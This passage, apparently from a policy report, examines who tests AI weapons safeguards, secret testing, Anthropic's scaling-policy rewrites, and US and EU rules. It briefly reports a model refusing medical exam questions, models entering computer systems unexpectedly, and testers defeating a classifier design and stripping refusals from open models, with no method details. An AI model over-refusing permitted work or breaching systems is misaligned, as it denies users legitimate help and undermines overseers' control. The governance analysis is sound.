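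Academics with ordinary accounts can publish what they like, but they see only what any customer sees. For example, the researchers who found Claude Fable 5 refusing medical exam questions couldn't tell which safeguard caused the refusals. Academics can remove the refusals from open-weight models and run any test they can afford, but that leaves few of the developer's safeguards to test.

| Tester | Unguarded version | Safeguards as users meet them | Time | Freedom to publish | Clearance |
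|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes, or a comparable model | From companies that cooperate | Before and after release | Partial | Possible |
| CAISI | Can make one from open weights | From companies that cooperate | A few days for Kimi K3 | Depends on its department | Possible |
| NNSA | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than a year | Findings unpublished | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Not disclosed | "Employee-like access" | Continuing | Yes, for risk assessments | Not disclosed |
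| Bounty hunters | No | Classifiers | Often many hours | Company sets the terms | Not needed for the set questions |
| Academics | Only for open-weight models | Yes, but can't see which one acted | Until the account closes | Yes | Rarely |

### Testing in secret

A tester who publishes the questions a model answered but should have refused gives attackers a list of things to ask. Developers can also train their next model on the list, which makes later scores meaningless. If the tester keeps the questions secret, outsiders can't check whether they were hard, relevant or even dangerous. SecureBio faced this problem with the one subject on which nearly every model failed, and told the public that the gap exists without saying what it is.

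Several measures can partly solve this problem. Researchers can publish harmless stand-ins, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its virology questions. They can also report a flaw to the company first and tell the public after it is fixed. This is normal practice in software security, and AISI has explored it for AI safeguards with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A second body could also inspect a random sample of the secret questions. If a tenth of a large set were badly chosen, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of including none of the bad ones. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it would no longer have to rely on the tester alone.

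Keeping a test's pass mark secret is harder to defend than keeping its questions secret. The blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an American scheme in which companies may submit models up to 30 days before release for government testing against a classified threshold. The government may have good reasons to hide which abilities worry it most, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a model that passed was harmless or just short of alarming.

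Much of what outsiders need to know wouldn't help an attacker. For example, testers can report how many hours they spent, their qualifications, the version of the model and whether they had access to a copy without safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues more generally that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith".

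### Promises a company can rewrite

A safeguard that passes an outside test protects people only as long as the company keeps it. Companies set out their intentions in voluntary frameworks. The first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023. By July 2026 it had gone through nine versions, five of them in 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that Anthropic was loosening its central principle in response to competition and that the new framework was non-binding.

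Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before the results came in. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could implement the strictest security measures alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

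Heidy Khlaaf, who had called the nuclear classifier theatre, was not persuaded. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing, and called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also thinks the company has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about present harms such as fraud.

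Outsiders can check whether Anthropic weakened any weapons safeguard, though they can't settle what its motives were. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, found that the company had not lowered any existing protection. They also point out that the old commitment was already conditional, because of its clause on competitors' models. The change is still a real loss, because the old policy implied that Anthropic would stop if its weapons safeguards failed badly and it couldn't repair them. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether the company would do so now.

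Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a firm pledge on chemical and biological weapons. The company will keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, red-teaming and bounties. This pledge is easier to check than most because the same testers could attack both systems and compare the results. But the standard is low, since paid testers found four methods that fully defeated a rebuilt version of that early design.

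The policy sets a higher standard for the industry as a whole. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that using its model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to requiring a meaningful safeguard, as defined here, because it concerns what people can achieve rather than which measures are in place. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it.

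The 2026 rewrite also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's list of risks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation, and suggest it may now think these weapons are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That could be why the September system card has no heading for nuclear weapons. The company may still be using its nuclear classifier, but it doesn't promise in the policy to keep it.

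The policy also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will review the weapons safeguards. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information. Crossing a weapons threshold doesn't trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, can ask for one, and METR has carried out several that the policy did not require. A third party also examines the company about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its procedures.

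Without outside checks, the public relies on Anthropic to report its own failings, which it sometimes does. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The second lapse is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and an outsider would have struggled to notice either problem.

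Even so, a promise that a company can rewrite may change what the company does in the meantime. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop the classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

### What the law requires

A law can require a weapons safeguard to exist, require the company to describe it, or require someone to show that it works. Only the last would reliably expose a symbolic safeguard, since a company can describe a useless filter in detail. The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

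| Measure | Force | Must a safeguard exist? | Must the company describe it? | Must anyone show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Yes, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | Yes, mainly to the regulator | Yes, to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Only if the company's own framework includes it | Yes, in public | No |
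| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework includes it | Yes, in public | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Monitoring of biological and chemical risks | A plan and timetable | An outside auditor should assess it, with no date for finishing |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with CBRN weapons. The law sets no minimum strength for safeguards. A company must explain how it uses third parties to judge whether its measures work, but it can comply by saying that it uses them very little. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

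California's law makes it riskier for a company to break a written promise, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a compliance framework separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy would not automatically break the law. The law's effect also depends heavily on enforcement. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

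After amendments, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline could matter if a jailbreak spreads, but the reporting rule doesn't require developers to prove beforehand that a safeguard holds.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring proof. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signatories must always include CBRN weapons among those risks. Their safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and before release they must justify to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also need independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Since August 2026, the European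 Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models. The code's main weakness is that each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. The public also sees much less of the evidence than the AI Office does.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The controls should monitor biological and chemical risks, among others. Mascellino's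 summary does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work a month before the standards they might audit against are due. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* focuses on models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, a response to that year's hacking incidents.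 An auditor could examine that problem thoroughly without ever testing whether a determined user can get help with a weapon.

It is also unclear who is qualified to do the work. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is fair. An accountant can confirm that a company has a red team and holds regular meetings about it, but judging whether the red team asked the right questions about virology takes a virologist, preferably one with access to the unguarded model.

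Congress is considering stronger measures, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the developer might first have to show that its safeguards work. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not itself set binding safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and give them a legal right to the kind of access that METR now has by invitation.
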